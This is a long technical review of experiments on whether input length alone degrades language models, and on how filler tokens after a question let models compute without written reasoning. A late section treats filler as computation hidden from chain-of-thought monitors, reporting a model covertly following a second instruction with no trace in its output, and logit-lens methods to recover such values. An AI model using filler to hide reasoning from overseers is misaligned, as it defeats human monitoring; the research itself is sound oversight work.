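Language models often do worse on long inputs than on short ones. Visible padding can't show whether length alone is the cause, because it adds content as well as length. A masked gap seems to separate the two, since it keeps the length but hides the content. In 2025, Yufeng Du and colleagues used masked gaps to argue that length alone hurts performance. In November 2026, Liu repeated their procedure and also tested the same filler without hiding it. In a retrieval task, the hidden filler seriously hurt performance, while the visible filler hurt it very little.

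### The case that length alone does harm

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Yufeng Du and colleagues split short problems that models can solve into evidence and a question, then put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the two. The tasks were adding three of 50 listed variables, grade-school mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and the HumanEval programming problems. The main models were Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3.

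A model might fail simply because it can't find the evidence. To check this, researchers asked the models in separate runs to recite the evidence and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of essays between the two, Llama recited 97% of the MMLU problems exactly, the same share as without filler, but its accuracy on those problems still fell from 63.2% to 39.0%.

They then made the filler less distracting, first by replacing the essays with whitespace and then by masking the filler. In another set of runs, they put the whitespace before the evidence, so the evidence stayed next to the question. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of filler.

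| Model and task | Essays between | Whitespace between | Masked gap between | Whitespace before the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sums | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 | −20.0 |
| Llama, mathematics | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 | −7.1 |
| Llama, MMLU | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 | −19.4 |
| Llama, programming | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 | −18.3 |
| Mistral, sums | −66.0 | −28.0 | −34.0 | −17.0 |
| Mistral, mathematics | −34.2 | −30.0 | −15.1 | −7.9 |
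| Mistral, MMLU | −20.3 | −14.0 | −11.8 | −10.1 |
| Mistral, programming | −34.8 | −11.0 | −7.9 | −9.8 |

Every figure is negative. The smallest masked loss, 7.9 points, amounts to 13 of 164 programming problems in a single run, so chance could explain much of it. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the larger losses. (For Llama's programming loss with whitespace, the paper's text has 19.4 points instead of the 31.7 in its detailed results.)

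Whitespace mostly did less harm to three commercial models. GPT-4o lost 7 points on mathematics and nothing on sums, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on mathematics. But a Claude model dropped from 82.2% to 14.6% on MMLU. That is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model was probably failing to answer in the required form.

The masked runs carry most of the argument, which has five steps:

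1. The models solve the short versions, so they have the ability that the task needs.
2. In a masked run, the model attends to the same tokens as in the short version, so no filler can distract it or dilute its attention.
3. The only remaining difference is the distance between the evidence and the question.
4. Distance has the same effect when the tokens in between are visible.
5. Part of the loss on any long input is therefore due to length alone.

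The claims about what masking leaves unchanged follow from the attention formula, but it is an assumption that distance has the same effect whether or not the tokens in between are visible. This can be tested. If it holds, visible filler should reduce performance at least as much as the same filler masked, because it creates the same distance and adds distraction.

The table already contains exceptions. Masking the filler lowered Llama's scores more than leaving the essays visible did on both mathematics, where the difference was 7 points, and programming. Two exceptions in single runs are not decisive, but they are a reason to test the assumption directly.

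The recital check is also incomplete, because it used essays as filler and so did not test retrieval under masking. If masking itself interferes with retrieval, the losses under masking did not occur "despite perfect retrieval".

Yufeng Du and colleagues also propose having the model recite the evidence, then solve the problem from a new, short prompt. When the original prompt included 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy on mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method is useful in practice, but it can't settle the dispute because the new prompt is shorter and also omits the essays.

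### The same filler, visible and hidden

Liu tested the assumption with a simple retrieval task. Each context contains one statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ends by asking for that code. The statement's place in the context varies between trials but not within one. Each trial has four conditions:

- *Short*: nothing surrounds the statement.
- *Neutral*: visible random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence fill the context.
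- *Masked*: a masked gap hides the same filler.
- *Competing*: statements in the same form fill the context, with nouns drawn at random from a list of 51.

The measure of harm is the loss relative to the short condition. If the model gives the correct code a probability of $p_{\text{short}}$ there and $p_c$ in condition $c$, the loss is

$$\Delta_c = \ln\frac{p_{\text{short}}}{p_c}.$$

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens. The losses for neutral and masked filler come from the runs with random numbers, while the accuracies cover all three kinds of neutral text.

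| Condition | Median loss | Probability of the correct code, relative to short | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.004 | 99.6% | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Masked | 1.20 | 30% | 0.48 to 0.54 |
| Competing | 4.76 | 0.9% | 0.11 to 0.21 (8,000 to 32,000 tokens) |

Hiding harmless text therefore reduced this model's accuracy by almost half. The loss grew with the gap. With random numbers as the hidden filler, accuracy was 0.93 at 8,000 tokens, 0.73 at 24,000 and 0.52 at 32,000. This is the opposite of what the length argument implies. It also means masking can damage retrieval itself, which the recital check would not have detected.

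The result doesn't hold equally well for all five models. The smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B lost only 0.1 to 0.4 nats to masking. Neutral text caused almost no loss up to 4,000 tokens in four models, but Liu tested it up to 32,000 only in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The fifth model, OLMo-2-1B, lost 0.57 nats to neutral text at 2,048 tokens.

The task itself accounts for part of the loss caused by competing statements. Because the nouns repeat, a context of 32,000 tokens contains about 50 statements that give the river a different code, and nothing marks which code is correct. If $n$ rival codes are as plausible as the intended one, even an ideal reader has an average loss of about $\ln(n+1)$, which is 0.69 for one rival and 3.9 for 50. Liu measured 1.37 for a single rival at 2,048 tokens, so about half of that loss was unavoidable. Statements with the same form but a different noun did little harm, so the experiment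 shows the effect of contradictory evidence more clearly than the effect of similar text. None of this affects the comparison between visible and masked filler, because neither contains a rival code.

### Why a gap differs from a long text

Liu attributes the damage to position gaps that never occur in training. In ordinary text, a token can attend to earlier tokens at distances 1, 2, 3 and so on, back to the start. The first visible token after a gap of 30,000 positions has no earlier token within that distance. An attention head that normally attends to the previous word has no word at the expected distance, so its attention goes elsewhere, and later layers use its unusual output.

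Position numbers outside the trained range are a different problem. *Jet-Long*, a 2026 paper on extending context windows, gives two reasons why RoPE models fail beyond their trained lengths: some rotation angles are new to them, and attention spreads over too many tokens. The paper does not discuss masked gaps, and neither reason fits them well. A gap of 30,000 is well inside Llama's 128,000-token window, and hidden tokens receive no attention.

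Long distances are also rare in training. A text of 32,768 tokens contains 32,767 pairs of tokens at distance 1 but only 2,768 at distance 30,000, and most texts are much shorter. Yufeng Du and colleagues themselves link their results to a bias in the positions that models are trained on. The two sides agree that training is part of the cause, but disagree about whether the loss counts as an effect of length. In the retrieval task, the evidence was equally far from the question when the filler was visible, so rare distances can't be the whole explanation, and the empty stretch between the evidence and the question must matter too.

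*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* provides independent evidence from much smaller gaps. It tested 33 base models on short tasks such as copying words and adding small numbers. The start of each prompt kept its position IDs, while the final question moved 16 to 1,024 positions further away, with no tokens in between. Accuracy changed significantly in 63 of 64 combinations of RoPE model and gap size. Across all the models, a gap of 64 changed accuracy by up to 44 percentage points. When edits kept the distances between visible tokens the same, only 40 of 948,000 answers changed in the 21 models without learned position vectors.

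Distances of 64 are very common in training, so length is a poor explanation for that damage. However, the experiment had no run with 64 visible neutral tokens, so it doesn't repeat Liu's comparison.

Visible filler may also help the model in a way that hidden filler cannot. Under the causal mask, filler tokens after the evidence can attend to it, and the question can then attend to them, so they could relay information across the gap. Filler can improve answers, as the next section discusses. Visible filler therefore doesn't test distance alone either, but it is still the better comparison for a claim about long inputs, because the tokens in a real long input are visible.

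### Attention left on the evidence

If competition for attention causes retrieval failures, the share of attention that remains on the evidence, $a^*$, should predict those failures better than context length does. Because $a^*$ is a softmax weight, it depends on both the number of other tokens and their attention scores.

Suppose the evidence has a score of 5, which contributes 148.4 to the softmax sum. A thousand unrelated tokens with a score of −5 add 6.7 in total, which reduces the evidence's share by about 4%. A single competing token with the same score as the evidence would instead add 148.4 and halve the evidence's share.

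To measure $a^*$, Liu found the eight heads in each model that attend most to the evidence in the short condition. In every other condition, $a^*$ is the average attention that these heads send from the last token of the question to the evidence. Across 126,473 trials in five models, at lengths of 512 to 2,048 tokens, $\ln(1/a^*)$ explained 35% to 58% of the variance in the loss, while the logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%. Results were similar in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, where $\ln(1/a^*)$ explained 32% to 33% and the logarithm of length 2% to 3%.

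In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stays near zero until the evidence's share falls to about 0.35, roughly half its value in a short context, and then rises steeply. This threshold would explain how a model can handle thousands of neutral tokens and then fail when a few rivals appear.

The measure explained less when no statement contradicted the evidence, only 2% to 10% of the variance, although there was little loss to explain in those contexts. Each range of lengths also spans only a factor of four, which limits how much of the variance length could explain. Most importantly, Liu observed attention without changing it, so low attention might accompany the failure without causing it. Dilution can't explain the harm from masking, because hidden tokens add nothing to the sum.

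### Reasoning may not behave like retrieval

The masked loss on exam questions is real. Liu reproduced it on 1,000 MMLU questions with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, which lost 11 to 18 points when a gap of 30,000 separated each question from its answer options. At 4,096 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B also took the test with visible filler:

| Filler | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5% |
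| Masked | 53.9% |
| Whitespace, visible | 36.0% |

Masking again did more harm than neutral text, though by a much smaller margin than in retrieval. Liu takes the whitespace result as a sign that some forms of length do hurt reasoning. But neutral text of the same length lowered performance by only 1.6 points, so most of the 23-point loss with whitespace must come from something about the whitespace. Thousands of consecutive spaces are an odd input. This also weakens the whitespace evidence for the length argument, since whitespace was supposed to be the least disruptive filler.

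Liu did not test visible filler on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens, so the drop of 11 to 18 points can't be attributed to the gap alone. Yufeng Du and colleagues provide part of the missing comparison. On MMLU, Llama lost 24.2 points with visible essays and 21.1 with masked filler, while Mistral lost 20.3 and 11.8. Visible text was therefore at least as harmful as the gap on these questions, the opposite of the retrieval result. It is unclear whether the essays' length or their content caused the harm.

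Reasoning may be more sensitive than retrieval. The retrieval task requires the model only to match one noun and copy one number, and an attention head with a strong match can lose much of its attention before the answer changes. Reasoning combines several pieces of information over many steps, so small disturbances can accumulate. If ten steps each succeed independently 98% of the time, all ten succeed only about 82% of the time.

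Long inputs can also change how a model reasons. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare before olympiad mathematics problems. Five recent models lost 2.5 to 9.8 points of accuracy and wrote 14% to 51% fewer reasoning tokens. The subject of the filler hardly mattered in two of the models, which were almost as accurate with mathematical lemmas and proofs as with Shakespeare.

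Much of the missing reasoning was checking. Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished solutions by Qwen3-32B, removed the last 64 tokens and let the model continue. It ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time without filler in the prompt and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of filler. With the filler, it also wrote words such as "wait" less often. A task that needs no checking, such as copying a code, would not show this effect.

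The filler came before the problem, so it didn't change the distances between the problem's tokens. In a RoPE model, the effect must therefore come from the visible text, not the higher position IDs. Shorter reasoning explains at most part of the effect. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on padded problems, its reasoning returned to almost its normal length, but filler still lowered its accuracy from 96.1% to 93.8%.

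Models can still solve easier problems in long inputs if the problems come last. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed grade-school mathematics problems in contexts of up to 64,000 tokens. With solved problems as filler, Qwen2.5-7B answered 94% of the problems at the end of the longest contexts, and 92% without filler. With neutral prose as filler, moving the problem to the middle changed accuracy by at most 4 points in three of five models, but Qwen2.5-7B lost about 30 points at both 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. Each condition had about 50 problems, too few to detect small effects, but this drop is much too large to be chance. The total length was the same, so the drop depends on the problem's position. Agents with long padding also did worse when the padding came after the task.

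### The visible control

Liu concludes from the dispute that any claim about the effect of length should include a visible control. In this control, neutral text that the model can attend to fills the same positions, while the evidence and the question stay where they are. If masking lowers performance more than the visible control does, the extra loss isn't due to length. The whitespace result suggests using several kinds of neutral text, because any one kind may lower performance for reasons unrelated to length.

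*Back to the Question* (2026) applies the same idea to models that read images. It replaces each distracting image with a black one of the same size, which keeps the number and positions of the image tokens. If distracting images lower accuracy by $\Delta_{\text{rnd}}$ and black ones by $\Delta_{\text{black}}$, the share of the harm due to content is

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{rnd}} - \Delta_{\text{black}}}{\Delta_{\text{rnd}}}.$$

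The formula's result depends heavily on the choice of control. In the retrieval results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, competing statements caused 4.76 nats of harm and visible neutral text caused 0.004, so content accounts for 99.9% of the harm. Using the masked run as the control would lower that share to 75% and wrongly attribute the remaining quarter to length.

In other experiments that vary content and length separately, content also matters more. In *MUDDLE* (2026), a benchmark of questions about documents, extra documents on the same topic lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-5-mini slightly more than random documents of equal length, which had almost no effect. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) put 1 to 300 tokens of irrelevant text before factual prompts and found that the text suppressed the correct answer, but that this effect stopped growing at about 50 tokens. If length were the cause, 300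 tokens should have suppressed the answer more than 50 did.

Several claims about length still hold when visible filler is used as a control. Masked gaps lower accuracy on a range of tasks, but this result applies only to gaps. Long stretches of visible, unrelated text can lower accuracy on reasoning tasks, including in models from 2026. Length alone does not lower accuracy on simple retrieval in Qwen2.5-1.5B up to 32,000 tokens, or in three other small models up to 4,000. Whether length alone lowers accuracy on reasoning tasks remains open. A direct test would give the same models the same problems at 30,000 tokens, with several neutral texts both visible and masked, and repeat each run to measure the noise.

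## Filler placed between a question and its answer

A row of dots between a question and its answer can raise a model's accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, but in many models and tasks it has no effect or lowers accuracy. These gains matter for studying positional edits because experimenters often use such text as a spacer, assuming that tokens without content only take up room.

### Why the place matters

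If three dots follow "Is ice cold?", each dot can attend to the whole question, so its residual stream can hold information about it. The last dot, which produces the answer, can also attend to the keys and values of the other two. If the dots come before the question, the causal mask prevents them from attending to it. Their vectors are the same whatever the question is, so they can't hold any part of the answer.

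*LLMs are mostly not helped by filler tokens* (2023) explains that filler after the question lets the model do more computation in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. In each layer, a token can use only what the layers below have computed, so the longest chain of dependent steps from question to answer can't exceed the number of layers, however much filler there is. Written reasoning removes this limit because each word the model writes becomes input to the first layer.

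The same post gives finding the greatest common divisor as a task where width could help. The usual method takes a series of remainders, and each step needs the result of the previous one. For 48 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. With enough parallel computation, a model could instead test every candidate from 1 to 18 at the same time and keep the largest that divides both numbers.

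### Early results

Models from 2023 and earlier mostly failed to use filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) recounts that Lanham and colleagues replaced written reasoning with periods in 2023 and found no benefit. *LLMs are mostly not helped by filler tokens* also reports no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, but GPT-4 improved strongly on some tasks and not at all on others. In 2024, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained small transformers to use dots, but this worked only when the training included worked solutions whose steps could run in parallel. A later commentary, *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning*, takes their result as evidence against long-term secret reasoning, because the dots helped only with parallel work.

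### Gains without special training

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (December 2025), Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, reported that many newer models benefit from filler without being trained to use it. Greenblatt showed models ten solved examples, then told them to answer mathematics problems immediately with only a number. In the filler runs, each problem was followed by a count ("1 2 3 ...") up to 300. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% of 907 fairly easy competition problems without filler and 51.0% with it. A net gain this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a million comparisons.

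The prompt told the model that the filler would give it extra space to process the problem, so the wording alone might have improved its answers. Greenblatt tested this with Opus 4.5, which scored 50.4% when the prompt didn't mention the filler and 51.1% when it called the numbers distractors. When the prompt said filler would follow but none did, the score was 45.8%, close to the baseline. The tokens themselves therefore caused the gain. Dots and dummy Latin text worked about as well as counting.

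Repeating the problem several times had a similar effect. The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on the competition problems and on generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations. The filler is a count to 300 for the competition problems and to 100 for the arithmetic. In the repeat runs, each competition problem appears five times and each arithmetic problem ten times.

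| Model | Competition, filler | Competition, repeats | Arithmetic, filler | Arithmetic, repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +5.8 | +6.0 | +11.9 | +13.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | +7.0 | +5.3 | +8.2 | +10.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +6.7 | +7.5 | +13.6 | +17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +7.2 | +6.6 | −21.4 | +15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | +2.1 | +4.0 | +1.2 | +8.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +2.2 | +1.6 | +1.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.1 | +4.2 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
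| GPT-4o | −0.8 | −0.1 | −0.8 | −0.7 |

GPT-4o gained nothing from either method, and most of the small changes in the lower rows could be chance. Filler helped Gemini 3 Pro with competition problems but lowered its arithmetic score by 21 points, while repeats raised that score. Whether filler helps a model can therefore depend on the task, so a loss on one task doesn't show that the model can't use filler at all.

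Adding more filler can lower scores. On arithmetic, Opus 4.5 scored 58.7% when the filler was a count to 100, but 55.5% when it was a count to 1,000. GPT-4.1 dropped from 15.8% without filler to 11.0% with a count to 1,000.

### Why repeats are different

Repeating the problem adds positions after the question, as filler does, but it also lets the model process the question again. Unlike in the first copy, every word in the second copy can attend to the whole question.

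In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested the effect of repeating the prompt on seven commercial and open models that they had asked not to reason. Repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and benchmark and never significantly lowered it. The gains were larger when the answer options came before the question, as one would expect if early tokens lacked information from later ones. On a task that listed 50 names and then asked for the 25th, repeating the prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97%.

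They also replaced the second copy with periods of the same total length, and accuracy did not improve. In these models, the benefit of repetition must therefore come from the repeated words, not the additional positions. In Greenblatt's tests of Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, however, plain filler did about as well as repeats. Repeats are a poor substitute for filler in a test of hidden computation, because a gain from them could come from the words or the positions.

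### Four tasks in two open models

Brauer and colleagues studied DeepSeek V3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. Both models have public weights, so the researchers could inspect activations as well as answers. They used four kinds of question that require working out at least one intermediate value. Before each question, the models saw five solved examples, each with its own filler, and they had to answer without written reasoning.

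| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding to one fact | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54% to 72% | not reported |
| Adding two facts | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% to 24% | 27% to 36% |
| Letter of a name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% to 70% | 69% to 75% |
| Chained equations | If bec = 50 and cad = 2 × bec − 21, what is 2 × cad − 29? | 31% to 61% | 18% to 36% |

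Kimi K2 received a somewhat easier version of the equations, so the two models' scores on that task are not comparable. The prompts also defined variables irrelevant to the question.

Filler made of dots, counting or the alphabet gave similar gains. Scrambled numbers or letters did about 10 points worse than ordered ones on one-fact addition, perhaps because an irregular sequence disrupts processing. Gains rose with the amount of filler, then levelled off and eventually declined.

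DeepSeek V3's net gain on two-fact addition was small, but many individual answers changed. With counting filler, 135 of the 1,500 problems (9%) went from wrong to right, and fewer went from right to wrong. Rounding alone flips answers both ways, so the difference between these two counts is better evidence of an effect than the 135 flips.

The effect also appears when the model writes the filler itself. Kimi K2.5, a successor trained to reason in writing, followed instructions to do this in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations was 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with 25 counting tokens, compared with 28.7% without filler.

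### The same filler before the question

Filler before the question gave no gain in Brauer and colleagues' tasks. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports the same comparison in Claude Opus 4.5, with the word "pause" as filler.

| Placement | Multiplying two four-digit numbers | Nested arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| No filler | 71.8% | 45.8% |
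| Before the question | 73.4% | 44.2% |
| After the question | 80.7% | 52.5% |

Filler before the question produces changes small enough to be chance. This is a strong control because both placements use the same tokens and give the prompt the same length. If length or the presence of odd tokens caused the gain, filler should help in either place. Filler after the question also separates the question from the answer, so the comparison is not perfect. However, the added distance is unlikely to cause a gain, and in the agent experiments long padding after a task did more harm than padding before it.

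### What the filler positions hold

A higher score doesn't show what the model does at the dots, so Brauer and colleagues looked for evidence in attention, the residual stream and the effect of replacing stored keys and values.

Without filler, the position that produces DeepSeek V3's answer gives the question at most 15.8% of its attention, at layer 40. With ten dots as filler, this falls to 3% or 4%, while the filler receives 13%. If the filler had taken attention from all other tokens in proportion to their shares, the question would have kept almost 14%, so most of the filler's attention comes from the question's share. In the middle layers, the filler tokens give the question 5% to 12% of their attention, so information can pass from the question to the filler and then to the answer. Attention weights alone can't show that the model uses this route, because a token can receive a lot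 of attention while contributing little to the output, as attention sinks do.

**Intermediate values.** The logit lens converts a residual stream vector from an earlier layer into token scores as if it came from the last layer. DeepSeek V3 had to add the atomic numbers of two elements, such as tungsten (74) and carbon (6), which sum to 80. In problems it answered correctly with ten dots, the first atomic number was the top-scoring number in up to 79% of cases at the label "Filler:", which precedes the dots. The second was the top-scoring number in up to 58% of cases at a later dot. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer.

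When the model answered incorrectly, the two atomic numbers usually still appeared in the scores across the filler but their sum did not, so the model had typically recalled both facts and failed to add them. Brauer and colleagues totalled each number's scores across the filler and found the sum among the top two numbers in 22% of correct cases and 2% of incorrect ones.

When DeepSeek V3 worked through the chained equations in writing, each value appeared in the residual stream just before the model wrote it. When it was given dots instead, the values appeared layer by layer in the same order as in a single pass without filler, but spread over many positions. This fits the argument that filler adds width but not depth.

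**KV-cache transplants.** To test whether the answer depends on this content, Brauer and colleagues ran DeepSeek V3 on pairs of similar questions, a donor and a target. They copied the donor's keys and values into the target's KV cache at the filler positions only. For example, if the target asks for Mozart's age at death plus 93 and the donor asks for Elizabeth I's age at death plus 93, the correct answers are 128 and 162. The target's text is unchanged, so a shift from 128 towards 162 must come from the transplanted keys and values.

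With 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the possible next tokens. The table shows how many ranks the donor's answer gained and how often it became the model's output. In the two-fact rows, the paired questions differ only in the first element.

| Task | Filler positions replaced | Ranks gained | Model gives the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | all | 85 | 13% |
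| Chained equations | all | 221 | 6.4% |
| Two facts | all 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| Two facts | the 12 where the lens finds the first number | 65 | 4.4% |
| Two facts | the other 41 | 12 | 0.0% |

The two-fact rows are the strongest evidence because they contain their own control. Twelve positions accounted for 93% of the effect, while more than three times as many positions elsewhere in the same row of dots had little effect. Damage from mixing two caches would not be so concentrated. The results for the second atomic number were similar.

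The transplant seldom replaced the target's answer with the donor's, which is unsurprising because the answer position can still attend directly to the target's question. On the equations, the transplant changed the answer in 35% of cases, mostly to something other than the donor's answer. The filler therefore holds information that the model uses, but it is not the model's only source.

Transplanting filler activations from one question to another also can't show whether the model did a calculation at the dots or worked out the result at the question and copied it there. In a discussion of *LLMs are mostly not helped by filler tokens*, a reader suggested this kind of swap, and the author replied that a drop in performance would not prove that filler provides extra computation. The rise in accuracy from 31% to 61% is partial evidence that it does, because filler can't alter the question's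 vectors, so any improvement must come from what happens after the question.

### Computation that a reader can't see

Filler matters for safety because one way to oversee a model is to read its written reasoning for signs of bad intent, and a row of dots gives the reader nothing to check. Brauer and colleagues show that someone with access to the activations can sometimes recover what the text leaves out. They applied the logit lens at every filler position in the second half of the layers, subtracted each token's average over other questions and ranked the remaining tokens. They used no correct answers to train or adjust the method.

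For one-fact addition in DeepSeek V3, the recalled fact was among the top two numbers in 85% of correctly answered cases. For two-fact addition, both facts were the top two numbers in 35% of cases in DeepSeek V3 and 74% in Kimi K2. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 interpreted the top 50 tokens, the two-fact rates rose to 82% and 90%. Some of that increase reflects Claude's own knowledge. After the researchers replaced the two correct numbers in DeepSeek V3's lists with random ones, Claude still named both in 39% of cases, probably because the lists included the names of the elements. The rates without Claude are therefore a better measure of what the activations reveal. The tasks also suited the method, since each had an intermediate value with a name. It is unknown whether the method would find something like an intention to deceive.

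Baherwani and colleagues asked whether filler can help a model follow a second instruction that leaves no trace in its reasoning. They told Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to output "N/A" if the product was odd. It did so for 33.5% of the odd products without filler and 44.5% with filler, while its accuracy on the other problems stayed at its usual level. Filler produced no significant gain on two harder conditions, based on division by 3 and by 7. The odd-product condition requires little hidden work, because a product is odd exactly when both factors end in an odd digit. With filler, Qwen3-235B went from 0% to 98.8% on this condition, but its multiplication became much worse.

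### Dependence on the model and the filler

Baherwani and colleagues also tested 13 models using a count from 1 to 100 as filler, after ten solved examples. The table leaves out three models whose commercial interfaces did not let the researchers control the start of the answer. One, Claude Opus 4.6, seemed to gain 30 points on arithmetic, but it wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of the filler runs. The researchers discarded those runs, and the remaining problems were probably easier than average.

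| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Change in points | Multiplication, no filler | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | +10.7 | 96.0% | +1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | +11.2 | 71.8% | +10.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | −1.8 | 70.6% | +7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | +8.7 | 61.0% | +4.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | −0.6 | 92.0% | +3.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% | −2.9 | 99.3% | −0.1 |
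| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | +0.6 | 77.0% | +5.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4% | +0.2 | 31.5% | +4.3 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | +1.5 | 42.2% | −3.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | −1.3 | 69.6% | −0.4 |

With 1,000 problems per test, changes of two or three points could be chance. The larger changes show that a model can gain on one task and not on another. Models that solved less than a quarter of the arithmetic problems gained nothing on that task, which suggests that filler can't make up for an ability the model lacks. DeepSeek V3.2 shows that a better baseline doesn't guarantee a gain.

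The type of filler also matters. Baherwani and colleagues tested Qwen3-235B with 17 types, including prime numbers, animal names and random tokens. Random numbers and the digits of pi hurt multiplication when the prompt had no solved examples but helped when it had ten. In general, the types that did the most harm without examples did best with them. A null result with one filler in one prompt format is therefore weak evidence about the model. So is a single gain, because a comparison of 17 types will produce some apparent gains by chance.

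Some filler lowers accuracy by disrupting the output format rather than the computation. Qwen3.5-397B solved 90.6% of the multiplication problems when the researchers ran it on their own hardware. Using animal names as filler reduced this to zero because the model stopped using the short answer format and wrote very long outputs. Using Fibonacci numbers left its accuracy about the same.

Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, found gains in much smaller models, without solved examples. They put spaces, periods, pads and other characters just before the cue "Answer:" in multiple-choice questions. The largest gain was 12.4 points, in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They interpret this gain as the result of extra computational capacity, which they say small models need most. That conflicts with Greenblatt's results, where weaker models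 gained least. Filler may instead have changed how the small model chose among the option letters. They also compared filler before and after the answer cue, but this doesn't settle which explanation is right, because both placements come after the question. Filler after the cue lowered accuracy, probably because the model tended to continue the filler instead of answering.

More than 64 pad tokens severely lowered accuracy in every model except Llama-3.1-8B, where the pad was a reused end-of-sequence token and gave the best results of any filler. This matches the earlier evidence that pad tokens are not interchangeable. With more than 1,024 filler tokens, accuracy fell to 20–30% in almost all cases, close to guessing.

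### A gain without access to the question

Filler can also raise accuracy when it holds no information about the question. Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems without solved examples and changed the attention mask so that the filler could not attend to anything before it. Using counting as filler raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9% with the normal mask and to 60.7% with the changed one. The log-probability of the correct answer rose by 0.63 and 0.64 nats respectively, nearly doubling its probability in both cases.

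Under the changed mask, the filler's vectors are the same for every problem, so the gain must have another cause, such as a shift in attention, the altered distance between question and answer, or a cue about the expected format. A format cue seems plausible because the prompt contained no examples of the format. The changed mask may also turn the first filler token into an attention sink, because that token can attend only to itself.

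This doesn't contradict the transplants, which used another model, other tasks and prompts with solved examples. Activations at the filler positions in Qwen3-235B did contain information about the answer on a different task, counting variables in code. With animal names as filler, a simple classifier trained on the average of these activations predicted the answer 70% of the time, compared with 56% without filler and 20% for guessing. But given the masking result, a gain from filler is not enough to show that a model did hidden work on the question.

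### One model across several studies

DeepSeek V3 appears in three of the studies, which makes it easier to separate the model from the other conditions.

| Study | Task | Solved examples | Filler | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brauer and colleagues | chained equations | 5 | dots or counting | +30 |
| Brauer and colleagues | one-fact addition | 5 | dots, counting or alphabet | +18 |
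| Brauer and colleagues | two-fact addition | 5 | 50 dots | +3 |
| Greenblatt | competition problems | 10 | count to 300 | +2.2 |
| Greenblatt | nested arithmetic | 10 | count to 100 | +1.3, within chance |
| Leviathan and colleagues | seven benchmarks | none | periods | no improvement |

The gain ranges from zero to 30 points in models with the same name, although the versions may differ. The number of solved examples can't explain most of that range, since Greenblatt used more than Brauer and colleagues and found much smaller gains. The lack of them might explain the result of Leviathan and colleagues, whose prompts had none and told the model to ignore the periods. That instruction is probably less important, because calling the filler a distraction made no difference to Opus 4.5.

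How much filler helps seems to depend most on the task, but the reason is unclear. DeepSeek V3 gained only 3 points on two-fact addition and ten times as much on the equations. This is surprising if filler helps mainly by allowing parallel work, because the model can look up the two facts independently, while each value in the equations depends on the one before. The equations may contain a different kind of parallel work, since the model has to match several variable names to their values and ignore the irrelevant ones. Or filler may help with recall and matching but not with the final addition, where the model usually failed on the two-fact problems. Greenblatt notes that filler seems particularly helpful for arithmetic, but that the results don't show whether it helps only there. In Brauer and colleagues' tests, filler also improved results on the letter questions, which involve no arithmetic.

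### Filler as a spacer

Dots placed after a question to move the answer to a later position may also change what the model can compute. So may neutral text used as a length control, if it follows the question or the evidence. Moving the filler in front of the question is a useful check, because the tokens and the total length stay the same but the filler can no longer attend to the question. Blocking that attention with a mask tests the same thing without moving the filler, though the mask can create an attention sink. Trying several types and amounts of filler guards against mistaking a quirk of one filler for an effect of position.

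Identical rows of dots can have different activations when they follow different questions, and the transplants show that this difference can affect the answer. Filler after a question therefore can't be assumed to have no effect, even when it means nothing to a reader.

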